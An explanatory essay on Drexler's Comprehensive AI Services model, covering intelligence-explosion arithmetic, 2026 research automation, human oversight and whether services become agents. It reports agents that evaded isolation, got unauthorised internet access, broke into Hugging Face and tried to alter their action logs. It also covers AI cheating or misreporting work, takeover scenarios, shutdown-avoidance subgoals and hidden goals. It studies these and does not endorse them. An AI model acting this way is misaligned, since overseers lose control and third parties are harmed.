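# Comprehensive AI services: fast AI growth without a single agent

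## What would fast AI growth without a single agent mean?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could grow from present-day software into systems that outperform people at every task. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the expectation that AI progress will end in one extremely capable machine with its own goals. In his model, AI takes over more and more of AI research, so progress accelerates, perhaps explosively. This produces a widening range of services, such as translation, engineering design, medical research and the building of further services. No single system has to contain them all or direct the process.

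### The older picture

The mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

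Good described a succession of machines, each designing the next. This doesn't require a machine to rewrite itself, or one machine to stay in charge throughout. But his condition about docility concerns a single machine, and later writers on AI risk developed that part of the idea.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) took up Good's passage and argued that an intelligence explosion would carry major risks to human existence. In his best-known scenario, a machine improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities. It then gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against opposition. In the last stage, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, the AI carries out its plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist. Two theses explain why it might do this.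 The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. A university seminar's outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, lists both as premises, along with the claim that the first such machine could bring every resource on earth under its control.

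### Three claims in one

This picture combines claims about speed, agency and power, and each can be true even if the next is false.

| Claim | How it could hold while the next one fails | Position in the CAIS model |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress becomes very fast | Many research groups automate their work, and each new tool speeds up the next, with no one system running the process | Yes |
| One agent embodies that progress | An agent improves itself quickly, but rivals and security systems keep pace with it | No |
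| That agent can take control of the world | (last claim) | Depends on circumstances, above all on how far ahead the agent is |

Earlier writers had already distinguished fast AI growth from the rise of a single agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to develop the older picture, devoted a section of a paper on intelligence explosions to "local versus distributed" ones. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) named two other forerunners, the economist Robin Hanson's arguments for an ecosystem of many AIs and an older discussion of "tool AI", software that works things out and leaves the acting to people. He thought that the two combined were more or less the thesis of CAIS in less polished form.

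Like Good, Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast AI could improve once it can do AI research. He argues that if AI can come to do any human task, it can come to do the tasks of AI research too. He considers automating all of that research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and the mechanisms for it were already at work when he wrote. Alexander's otherwise clear review gets this wrong, describing such automation as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice.

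Drexler's "no" to the second claim rejects only the idea that fast progress requires a self-transforming agent. AI research consists of loosely connected technical jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of them calls for a system that can do everything, so a self-transforming agent has no natural part in making progress fast. Drexler thinks people will probably build one anyway, unless someone actively prevents it, because so many of them want to realise the dream.

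Drexler's discussion of control starts from Bostrom's definition of a "superpower". An agent has a superpower in an area such as hacking or strategic planning when its ability there substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes superpowers from "supercapabilities", which are merely enormous by present standards. Very advanced AI has supercapabilities, but an agent that arrives in a world full of equally capable services may have no superpowers.

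Fast progress with proprietary tools could also open a wide gap between a leading organisation and its rivals. People could then gain a decisive lead without any self-directed machine. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar point in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world, and the actor in his example was a company.

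### Where the model came from

In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) traced his interest in AI safety to conversations around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write up the ideas. Decades later he did, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers, in a series of online documents that he released between December 2016 and November 2018. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, published the collection in 2019 as a technical report with the same title as the talk.

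Drexler's report still reads as a collection. Its forty sections overlap, and he admits that he made only a modest effort to make their terms consistent. Readers who disagree about what he meant can often each find a passage that supports their view, so the definitions need some care.

### Services and agents

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client. In his talk, he added that the system does something someone supposedly wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources. Most of his argument rests on these limits. The client may be a person or another program. Inside a self-driving car, for example, perception, planning and guidance are services to other parts of the car. A system that acts without a client does not provide a service, however intelligent it is.

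Drexler defines agents more loosely. When an audience member asked at what point a complex service becomes an agent, he replied that no sharp definition exists. He would use the word for a system that is best thought of as directed towards goals, and that does some planning and interacts with the world. The self-driving car is an agent by that test, but it is also a service, since the passenger chooses the destination and the job ends on arrival. Agents differ in how long, broad and open-ended their goals are, and one with a short, narrow goal can fit both definitions.

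An AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent lies at the far end of that range. Drexler uses the term for a single general system that pursues open-ended goals in the world and contains the machinery for improving itself, so the developer and the product are the same system. In CAIS, they are separate. For example, development services build and test a translator, but the translator people use contains no machinery for AI research.

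This separation lets engineers test a component on its own, limit the information it receives, or have a rival system criticise its output. But Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents, and that an AGI agent could branch off from the services path. A company could gradually give a service longer-term goals and broader permissions without crossing an obvious boundary.

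### A translator with vast knowledge

Translation is the standard example of a service that could be extremely intelligent without being an agent. Good translation requires knowledge of chemistry for a chemistry textbook, of human motives for a novel, and of history, philosophy or engineering for many other texts. But even a translator that knew more about the world than any person does would still be a function from string to string. It would take in a text, return it in another language, and then the task would end. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency pushes the system to use its computation only for translation. Drexler concludes that such a system would operate at a superintelligent level and have general knowledge of the world without being an agent.

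The example had some basis in the technology of the time. Google researchers had trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), no more than a model for one pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. In Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal patterns whatever their language. Drexler took this as a sign that the networks represented meaning largely independently of language. The systems were still doing the same task, translating text.

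The translation example shows that extensive knowledge does not by itself make a system an agent. It shows less about AI in general, because translation is close to the most favourable case. The task has a clear end, and the system need not act on anything outside the text. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this, and he warns that the risks could be enormous if an autonomous corporation applied a similar understanding of the world to the unconstrained pursuit of profit.

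### Why "comprehensive" can replace "general"

A translation service cannot design a rocket. In Drexler's model, generality comes from the whole collection of services, and above all from the service that develops new ones, because he sees general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities.

People tend to place that ability inside a mind because humans learn and use their skills with the same brain. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Even in humans, learning and performance can be separated. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that person intelligent. Machine learning routinely separates the two, since a training process produces a system and the released version can then run as fixed software that learns nothing more.

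Developing new abilities can therefore be a service too. When someone requests a task that no existing service covers, development services clarify the request, then design, train and test a system for it. Humans still guide the work, since someone has to want the new service and judge whether it does the job.

Drexler said in his talk that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive," plays the role of the G in AGI, for "general." He avoided the term "AGI" because people usually use it to mean an AGI agent. He explained that "comprehensive" describes a limit, a little like "infinite." Services keep widening in scope and improving in quality, and the argument does not depend on the set ever being complete.

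This collection also includes agents as products. Customers will want cars that drive themselves and software that plans and acts, and development services can supply them, ideally as stable systems with limited tasks. Drexler states that comprehensive services would extend to building "unaligned" AGI agents, whose goals conflict with those of people. However, he expects powerful services to be available first, so such an agent would appear in a world that already had advanced AI for advice and security.

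This broad definition makes the model hard to refute by example. If comprehensive services include everything an AGI agent could do for anyone, critics can't point to a useful task that only the agent could perform. Drexler accepts this, and says that anyone who raises such an objection has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as unfeasible or incoherent. The remaining dispute is whether separate services could perform all these tasks, and do so as well and as cheaply as a more unified system, which is a question of engineering and economics.

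### Description, forecast and advice

Drexler says his model both describes AI development and prescribes a course for it, and the descriptive part includes a forecast.

The description was a largely accurate account of the AI industry around 2019. Researchers were gradually automating the process of developing AI, and their products performed particular tasks, such as translating languages, recognising faces, steering cars and beating masters of the board game Go.

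The forecast is that the same pattern will scale until services can perform nearly every task at a superhuman level, perhaps quickly and without requiring a technological break. An accurate description of how the industry worked in 2019 lends this some support, but the forecast could still fail simply because the industry changes its methods.

Drexler advises developers to deliberately keep building separate services. Diverse systems can compete with one another and check one another's proposals, which he regards as a way to avoid the classic dangers of a single self-modifying agent. He also thinks the advice is easy to follow, since developers are already working in this direction. But if they were certain to continue, they would hardly need the guidelines. If they turned towards unified agents instead, the forecast would fail and the advice would become more urgent, though also harder to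 follow.

Drexler repeatedly writes that high-level services "will (or readily could)" come before AGI agents, which blurs the difference between a forecast and a claim about what is possible. Evidence about what companies build can count against the forecast, but it would remain true that services readily could come first even if every major developer had chosen to build agents.

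## How can AI progress feed on itself if no system rewrites itself?

Drexler starts from the premise that advances in AI will let machines take over, or at least speed up, every task that people do. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that machines don't yet handle, so machines will take over or speed up every part of AI research. Faster research then brings further advances, and no program has to edit its own code.

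The argument depends mostly on its opening supposition, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis and does not try to prove. Doubts about whether a machine will ever be good at, for instance, choosing which research question deserves a year's work count equally against the self-improving agent, which would need the same ability. Drexler also points out that drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify what is inside it, so a machine that could improve itself unaided would have to contain the equivalent of a whole AI laboratory. It would be harder to build than a set of separate services because it would also have to hold all of this together in one autonomous system.

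The automation Drexler could point to at the time was narrow. Programs searched for good training settings, better learning rules and better network designs, but people still had to define the range of possibilities for each search. He expected that job, along with fundamental innovation, to depend on human insight for some time. He still thought narrow automation could matter a great deal, because much of research consists of building, testing and combining existing ideas.

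Drexler also argues from the order of events in the classic takeover story, where a machine becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and planning to seize control of it. For a while, then, its owners have a system that is excellent at AI development and not yet dangerous. They could use it for ordinary research, and he sees no good reason to seal it in a box and let it work on itself instead. This shows that the owners would have an alternative, but in a very fast intelligence explosion they might have only weeks to choose it.

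### Improvement without self-modification

Machine learning separates improving a system from using it, so a system does not learn by doing its work, as people do. This is true even of systems that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. The reward shapes its behaviour during training, but the finished system acts without receiving any reward.

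Developers of self-driving cars can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car. The whole fleet improves although no car modifies itself. One could call this self-modification if the system were defined to include the cars, the data centre and the engineers. Drexler accepts that the term may be convenient when new code automatically replaces old, but he objects to treating self-modification as the default, because central development can use far more data and lets engineers test each version before releasing it.

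AI research can follow the same pattern. A program that designs networks may help produce a better program for designing networks. The old version remains unchanged, so developers can compare the two and keep the old one if the new one misbehaves.

### The tasks that stay slow

The three-step argument implies that every task in AI research can get faster. It doesn't establish how much faster research as a whole becomes, which depends heavily on the tasks that lag behind.

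If AI speeds up 80 days of a 100-day research project tenfold, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed five times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The limit of five assumes that plenty of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relaxes this assumption in an economic model of AI research. A thousand experiments might, for example, partly replace a senior researcher's judgement about which one to run. When AI can do 80% of tasks, the model also gives a ceiling of five if there is no substitution between tasks, but about 62 at its baseline level of substitution. Both figures are upper bounds that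 assume unlimited AI labour. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the level of substitution as well as the share of tasks AI can do.

The 80% could also rise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the longest tasks that models can complete half of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. That limit has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using METR's measurements, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates some 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. Starting from 80%, one doubling would leave 8% of the work to people and raise the simple ceiling from 5 to 12.5. He makes the strong assumptions that a model can do every task below its limit and none above it, and that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's set of 96.

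Some of the slow parts involve no thinking. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Experiments also need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power. The result depends on how the paper models experiments. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, thinking and computing power are strong complements, so more researchers, human or artificial, would achieve little without more chips.

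Better algorithms might loosen this bottleneck by also reducing the resources that experiments and training runs need. That works only if small experiments remain a good guide to very large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from small scales to some extent, but nobody has shown how far up in scale those extrapolations will stay accurate.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Even if AI could do all the research, progress might slow down because the easy discoveries come first. A second calculation shows what determines whether it slows.

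Software efficiency is how much useful work a given stock of chips can do. If AI systems are the researchers and the number of chips is fixed, doubling efficiency is like doubling the research staff. Economists use r for the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Efficiency therefore grows as cumulative research to the power r.

If r = 1.25, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or about 1.74, for efficiency to double. Each doubling requires 1.74 times as much new research as the one before, but the researchers have become twice as fast, so it takes 1.74 / 2, or about 0.87 times as long. If r = 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much new research as the last, so it takes 1.19 times as long even though the researchers are again twice as fast. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the one before.

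| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Taken literally, the top row implies that infinitely many more doublings would follow within another year. No physical system can do that, so r would have to fall at some point, and progress accelerates only while r stays above one.

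Neither calculation involves an agent, so the numbers would be the same whether the research came from a single machine or from thousands of programs and people in separate teams. But the results have to reach everyone in the loop. If companies keep their methods secret, each runs its own loop, with its own stock of research and its own pace.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is an influential attempt. For large language models, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins accounted for part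 of that. Forethought settled on a halving time of six months as a compromise and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort. Tadepalli summarises its range for r as 1 to 4.

His own central estimate is only 1.07. He gets it by dividing the doubling time of research staff at leading laboratories, a little under ten months, by the doubling time of efficiency, about nine months. Using Forethought's figure of six months for efficiency would give about 1.6. A three-month disagreement over one measurement is therefore the difference between a process that accelerates strongly and one that barely sustains itself.

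In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated central values of about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. The lowest of the published estimates Tadepalli collects is 0.83, for computer chess. At 1.9, each doubling would take a little over 70% as long as the last. At 0.83, each would take about 15% longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. They stress how uncertain the inputs are. Two of the paper's 22 authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also wrote Forethought's earlier analysis, so the two works are not fully independent.

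There are reasons to doubt the data. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe serious problems in measuring both research inputs and the resulting progress, which is why they call for experiments. A reader of a similar forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objected that half the inputs to one of the forecast's key estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. We also can't learn from history what happens to r when the researchers are machines, which may duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do.

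Tadepalli's model combines the two calculations, so it produces an explosion only if two conditions hold. AI must take over tasks fast enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold back progress. Efficiency must also rise faster than new ideas become harder to find, because automating more tasks with the same chips spreads the same AI labour more thinly. He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% of the runs exploded, a figure he warns is not a probability. The effect of efficiency growth is more informative. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

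### AI research in 2026

By 2026, the automation that Drexler described had gone far beyond searching for training settings. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But this share is an imperfect measure, because writing code is only one part of research.

Anthropic has also published a broader measure. Its staff sorted the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By the same arithmetic as in the 100-day project, if AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because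 AI also helps with much of the remaining work. Still, AI could write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its progress.

Google says, in a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, that its staff use AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, though how much they use it depends on the task. Such wide use does not show how much AI speeds up the research.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, went further and named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark, from an interview published on 29 November 2026, came without a measurement, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

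He used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation of systems. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement, since scientists are still involved and the process produces a different system. The industry now commonly calls it recursive self-improvement, which is the older and more dramatic name.

Chan and colleagues collect results that show more clearly which research tasks AI can do. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023 they managed only tasks that take experts a few seconds. Working on their own, AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety. In some situations they also predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a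 paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and then people have to step in. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system can also do well on a benchmark without making anyone more productive.

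Drexler expected machines to speed up the testing of ideas while people supplied the fundamental ones. Predicting which ideas will succeed lies somewhere between the two, so the boundary between machine and human work may be moving. But as long as some tasks need people, those tasks limit the speed of the whole process, as in the 100-day project.

Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

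### Can people watch without slowing it down?

If progress does feed on itself, the people in the loop become the bottleneck, and companies in a race might be tempted to remove them. Drexler argues that companies would lose nothing by keeping people in charge, provided those people oversee the right parts of development.

When people participate directly in research, for instance by approving each experiment, the research has to wait for them. They can guide and monitor it while it continues. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the capabilities of what the research produces, and stepping in when something looks dangerous. Drexler concludes that basic research could run at full speed with guidance and monitoring alone. He considers this acceptable because basic research produces algorithms, training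 methods and tools, which need not affect the outside world. Applications do affect it, so people should be closely involved in developing them. He doesn't count that involvement as a delay, since finding out what people want is part of making a useful product.

This depends on keeping the research contained, and in 2026 containment failed at OpenAI. The company had given roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete, each in isolation from the others. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents set up a makeshift message board and used it to coordinate. They obtained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This happened during testing rather than in a released product, and Drexler lists devising tests as a technical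 part of AI research.

He could fairly answer that his argument is about what is possible, and that OpenAI could have isolated the agents better. Chan and colleagues recommend, among other things, that companies run some tests on networks with no outside connection. Such precautions might take little time once they are in place. But the incident also included an attack on the monitoring. If an overseer relies on a record of the agents' actions and the agents can alter that record, being outside the loop helps the overseer little.

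Faster research is also harder to oversee. Suppose research moves at ten times today's pace and a thorough safety review takes five weeks. By the time the review ends, the field has made about a year's progress at today's rate. The company can wait for the reviewers, in which case oversight does slow research down, or it can carry on and receive a verdict on systems it has already replaced. Drexler hopes that AI will do much of the monitoring, so that oversight can keep up. Chan and colleagues think that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem, and they add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to spot what has gone wrong.

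Drexler's claim therefore holds only in part. People can set goals for AI research and observe it without slowing it down. But monitoring protects people only if they can halt the research, and every halt delays it. The total delay would depend on how often something goes wrong and how quickly people can find out why.

### Are the automated researchers services or agents?

By Drexler's definitions, an automated researcher can be both a service and an agent. The pipeline that wrote the workshop paper provided a service because it delivered a bounded result. It also came close to being an agent in his loose sense, because it generated its own ideas and ran experiments to test them. Neither label implies that the pipeline had any aim beyond finishing the paper.

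Drexler did not expect agents to have this role. In his account of automated research, agents are "useful products, not necessary components", and many specialised tools each do part of the work. By 2026, OpenAI was using agents that write and run code to train, test and secure its future models, so agents had become working parts of the process. This doesn't make his statement false, because he said only that agents were not necessary, and the same research might be possible with less agent-like tools. But as a description of how companies would automate research, it has held up less well than the argument that no system needs to rewrite itself.

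Some researchers accept that agents will do the work but still reject the idea of a single mind. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to be social. They suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Like Drexler, they describe a distributed process, but in theirs agents do the work.

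The Hugging Face break-in raises a harder problem for the idea of a bounded service, because limiting the task of OpenAI's agents did not limit what they did to other people's computers. Drexler argues that strong optimisation keeps a system on its task, because developers who reward efficiency leave its components with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents had goals beyond their assignment, but they used means that nobody had authorised. They did so together, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone.

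## Why would a collection of AI services not amount to one agent?

In debates about AI safety, Drexler often encountered the assumption that a system of rational agents can, or even must, count as one larger agent. If so, a world full of AI services would still contain the single powerful agent of earlier accounts, spread over more computers. Drexler calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak".

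Drexler argues that a service with a bounded task has little use for power, and that training for the task removes abilities the task doesn't need. He also argues that the mathematics of rational choice doesn't give a service further goals, and that combining services doesn't give them a common goal. All of these arguments have weak points, some of which he concedes.

### Minds as the model of intelligence

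Drexler traces the assumption that a collection of AI services would amount to one agent to a habit of thought. Researchers who wanted to avoid treating AI as human modeled it as an abstract rational agent, which has goals and picks the actions that best serve them. They removed human values and weaknesses but kept the role of a mind in guiding decisions, which he calls a "mind-shaped slot". Anyone who starts from this model will look for a single decision-maker, even in a pool of separate programs.

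Much of what people expect of advanced AI comes from biology. An animal lives as an individual, learns from its own experience and has to stay alive continuously, whereas a program can start on demand, draw on the experience of thousands of other systems and stop when the job is done.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) thinks biology is still a good guide to AI. Humans are the only general intelligence we have seen, and they are individuals with open-ended goals. He expects AI to be similar, especially if progress comes more from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as in evolution, than from principled design.

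Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, compares what evolution and AI development select for. Evolution kept the organisms that survived and reproduced, so animal intelligence developed to serve survival. AI developers keep the parameters that do well on training tasks and the products that people find useful. A system's own survival is not part of the objective, and Drexler compares the process to breeding cattle and dogs. This answers part of Ngo's point, since selection for usefulness need not produce a drive to survive. But if the most useful systems are those that pursue long-term goals on their own, the same selection will favour agents.

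### Bounded tasks and the use of power

The older picture relies on instrumental subgoals to explain why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might seize control. Bostrom's list of these subgoals includes survival, resources, greater intelligence, better technology and protecting the present goal from change. Drexler accepts the list but points to its conditions. Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals, not all goals, and his argument concerns goals about the future. A translation program's task, for example, ends when it has translated the sentence, and copying itself to another computer would not improve the translation.

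Drexler also turns the orthogonality thesis to his own use, since it implies that very high intelligence can go with a very small goal.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would help with many of the goals an agent might have from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. Drexler's argument about bounded tasks is an objection to the first claim, because extra power would not help the translator do its task.

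A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Minsky observed that converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. The limits therefore have to cover time and resources as well as the topic. For example, a factory that will make better chips next year can't help a program that has ten minutes to choose a move.

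Other computers on the same network might still be useful within the ten minutes. Ngo asked whether a service that could seize more resources for its bounded goal would do so, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that it would. Shah hoped that no service would be able to seize large resources and use them effectively before its time ran out. This protection depends on what the service can reach and how fast it works, so it weakens as systems become faster and better connected. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers when their only task was to complete a set of tests.

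Drexler's definition also limits a service's resources, but it doesn't enforce that limit. If the system's goal gives no weight to the limit, only the security around the system keeps the system within it.

Drexler argues that large projects do not need large goals, because the work can be divided into tasks that each end at a set time, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, checking quality and making upgrades. A space programme could last for decades without any of its services having a goal that extends beyond the next week. It is harder to say whether the service that coordinates the programme could have equally short-term goals.

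### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler argues that strongly optimising an AI system for a bounded task makes it less dangerous, because optimisation removes abilities the task doesn't need. A competitive race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers because its engineers left out whatever didn't help it race. Other writers on AI risk often treat strong optimisation as a source of danger, because a more powerful search may find more drastic ways to reach its goal.

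The same thing happens to software if its developers penalize it for the resources it uses. Suppose they score a translator on quality and deduct a point for each unit of computation. An ability that uses three units and adds one point of quality lowers the total, so training tends to remove it. Abilities such as planning a car's route or planning a coup don't improve a translation, so training tends to remove them too. This works only if the task has limits in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes resource use and unwanted side effects. Drexler considers these natural conditions for a service.

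By the same arithmetic, training keeps any ability that raises a service's score more than it lowers it. If skill at misleading customers takes three points from a sales service's score and adds five, the service will tend to acquire that skill. A penalty for side effects can prevent this only if the scoring process detects the deception. Drexler suggests flagging such behaviour with models that predict human approval, trained on large collections of human opinion. These models would help as long as their predictions stayed accurate in situations unlike those in their training data.

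The argument also does not show that a system is safe when its objective is open-ended. In Drexler's own example, someone lets a trained system read and write anywhere on the internet and tells it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall. Stronger optimisation would make it better at finding such schemes.

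He also wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. The general-purpose models that now translate can also plan routes, because their developers chose to train one model for many tasks. Optimisation removes abilities that the objective doesn't reward, but these models were trained on a broad objective.

### Planning while in use

The race-car argument is about what training puts into a system. Shah objects that the worrying systems are those that keep learning or planning while in use. Developers may train a system to pick up new tasks quickly, or keep training it after its release. Even a network whose parameters never change can revise its plans if it can write to a file. It can save a plan one day, then read it the next day, work out what failed and write a better one, so a plan can run for months even if each session is short.

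Two years later, Shah added that people might not notice a system preparing to seize power. The system could make a plan, read textbooks on whatever the plan required, such as genetics, and act only when it was confident of success, so it wouldn't have to learn by trial and error.

Training may also produce a goal that nobody specified. AI safety researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that searches for ways to reach some goal, which may differ from the one its developers had in mind. This can happen because training scores a system's behaviour, not the goal behind it. Suppose a hospital rewards its scheduling service for short waiting lists. One system aims to treat patients sooner, and another aims to make the recorded list short. If neither can edit the record, they may behave identically and earn the same score. If both can edit it, the second can shorten the list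 without treating patients sooner, which is not what the hospital wants.

Drexler's limits reduce this risk but do not remove it. Shah thinks it is reasonable to expect that systems trained for particular bounded tasks won't search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worries about hidden goals.

Drexler grants in his 2025 essay that AI systems can come to act as if they sought their own survival. Possible causes include reinforcement learning, imitation of the goal-directed people in the training data, designs that maintain persistent goals, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change. This position is easier to defend than the claim that services will have no such tendencies, but it is less reassuring, since ordinary language models learn from human writing and many also go through reinforcement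 learning.

### What rational choice requires

Another route from intelligence to dangerous goals goes through decision theory. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for rational choice between gambles, in which each possible outcome has some probability. In plain words, a rational agent's preferences have to satisfy four conditions:

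- The agent can compare any two gambles, though it may find them equally good.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of C.

They proved that an agent meeting these conditions acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. For example, if A has utility 1, C has utility 0, and the agent finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B must have utility 0.7. The agent would refuse to swap B for a coin toss between A and C, because the toss has an average utility of only 0.5.

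Even a highly rational AI need not be maximising something in the world, because the conditions for rationality only require its choices to be consistent and leave open which outcomes it values most. Drexler points out that a program meets them if it never does anything, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself. An AI translator can also meet them, however much knowledge it uses.

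Shah made the same point more generally. Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but illustrates his view with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If whatever the creature in fact does has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the creature maximises its utility perfectly. Utilities can be assigned like this for any behaviour, so AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence, meaning preferences that fit together in this way, doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

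Grace replies that coherence can still push systems towards goal-directed behaviour, for example during training. A trading program might pay a cent to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. After three trades it would hold the same fruit and have lost three cents. Developers who grade it by its bank balance will train this behaviour out, and the resulting program will behave much more like one that pursues money.

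The pressure in this example comes from the developers' decision to grade the balance. The theorem describes how a system with preferences over outcomes should choose between them, but it doesn't establish whether a given system has such preferences. Drexler is therefore right that no theorem implies a capable service will become an agent with wide ambitions. But developers who train a system on whether its code works or its sales go through are also grading outcomes, so there is still a practical reason to worry that it will become one.

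### Three services and a circular vote

Even if every service maximises some utility function, the group as a whole need not maximise one. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents. Game theory also shows that rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached.

An eighteenth-century voting puzzle from the Marquis de Condorcet illustrates the problem. Suppose three services each rank three bridge designs by their own standard.

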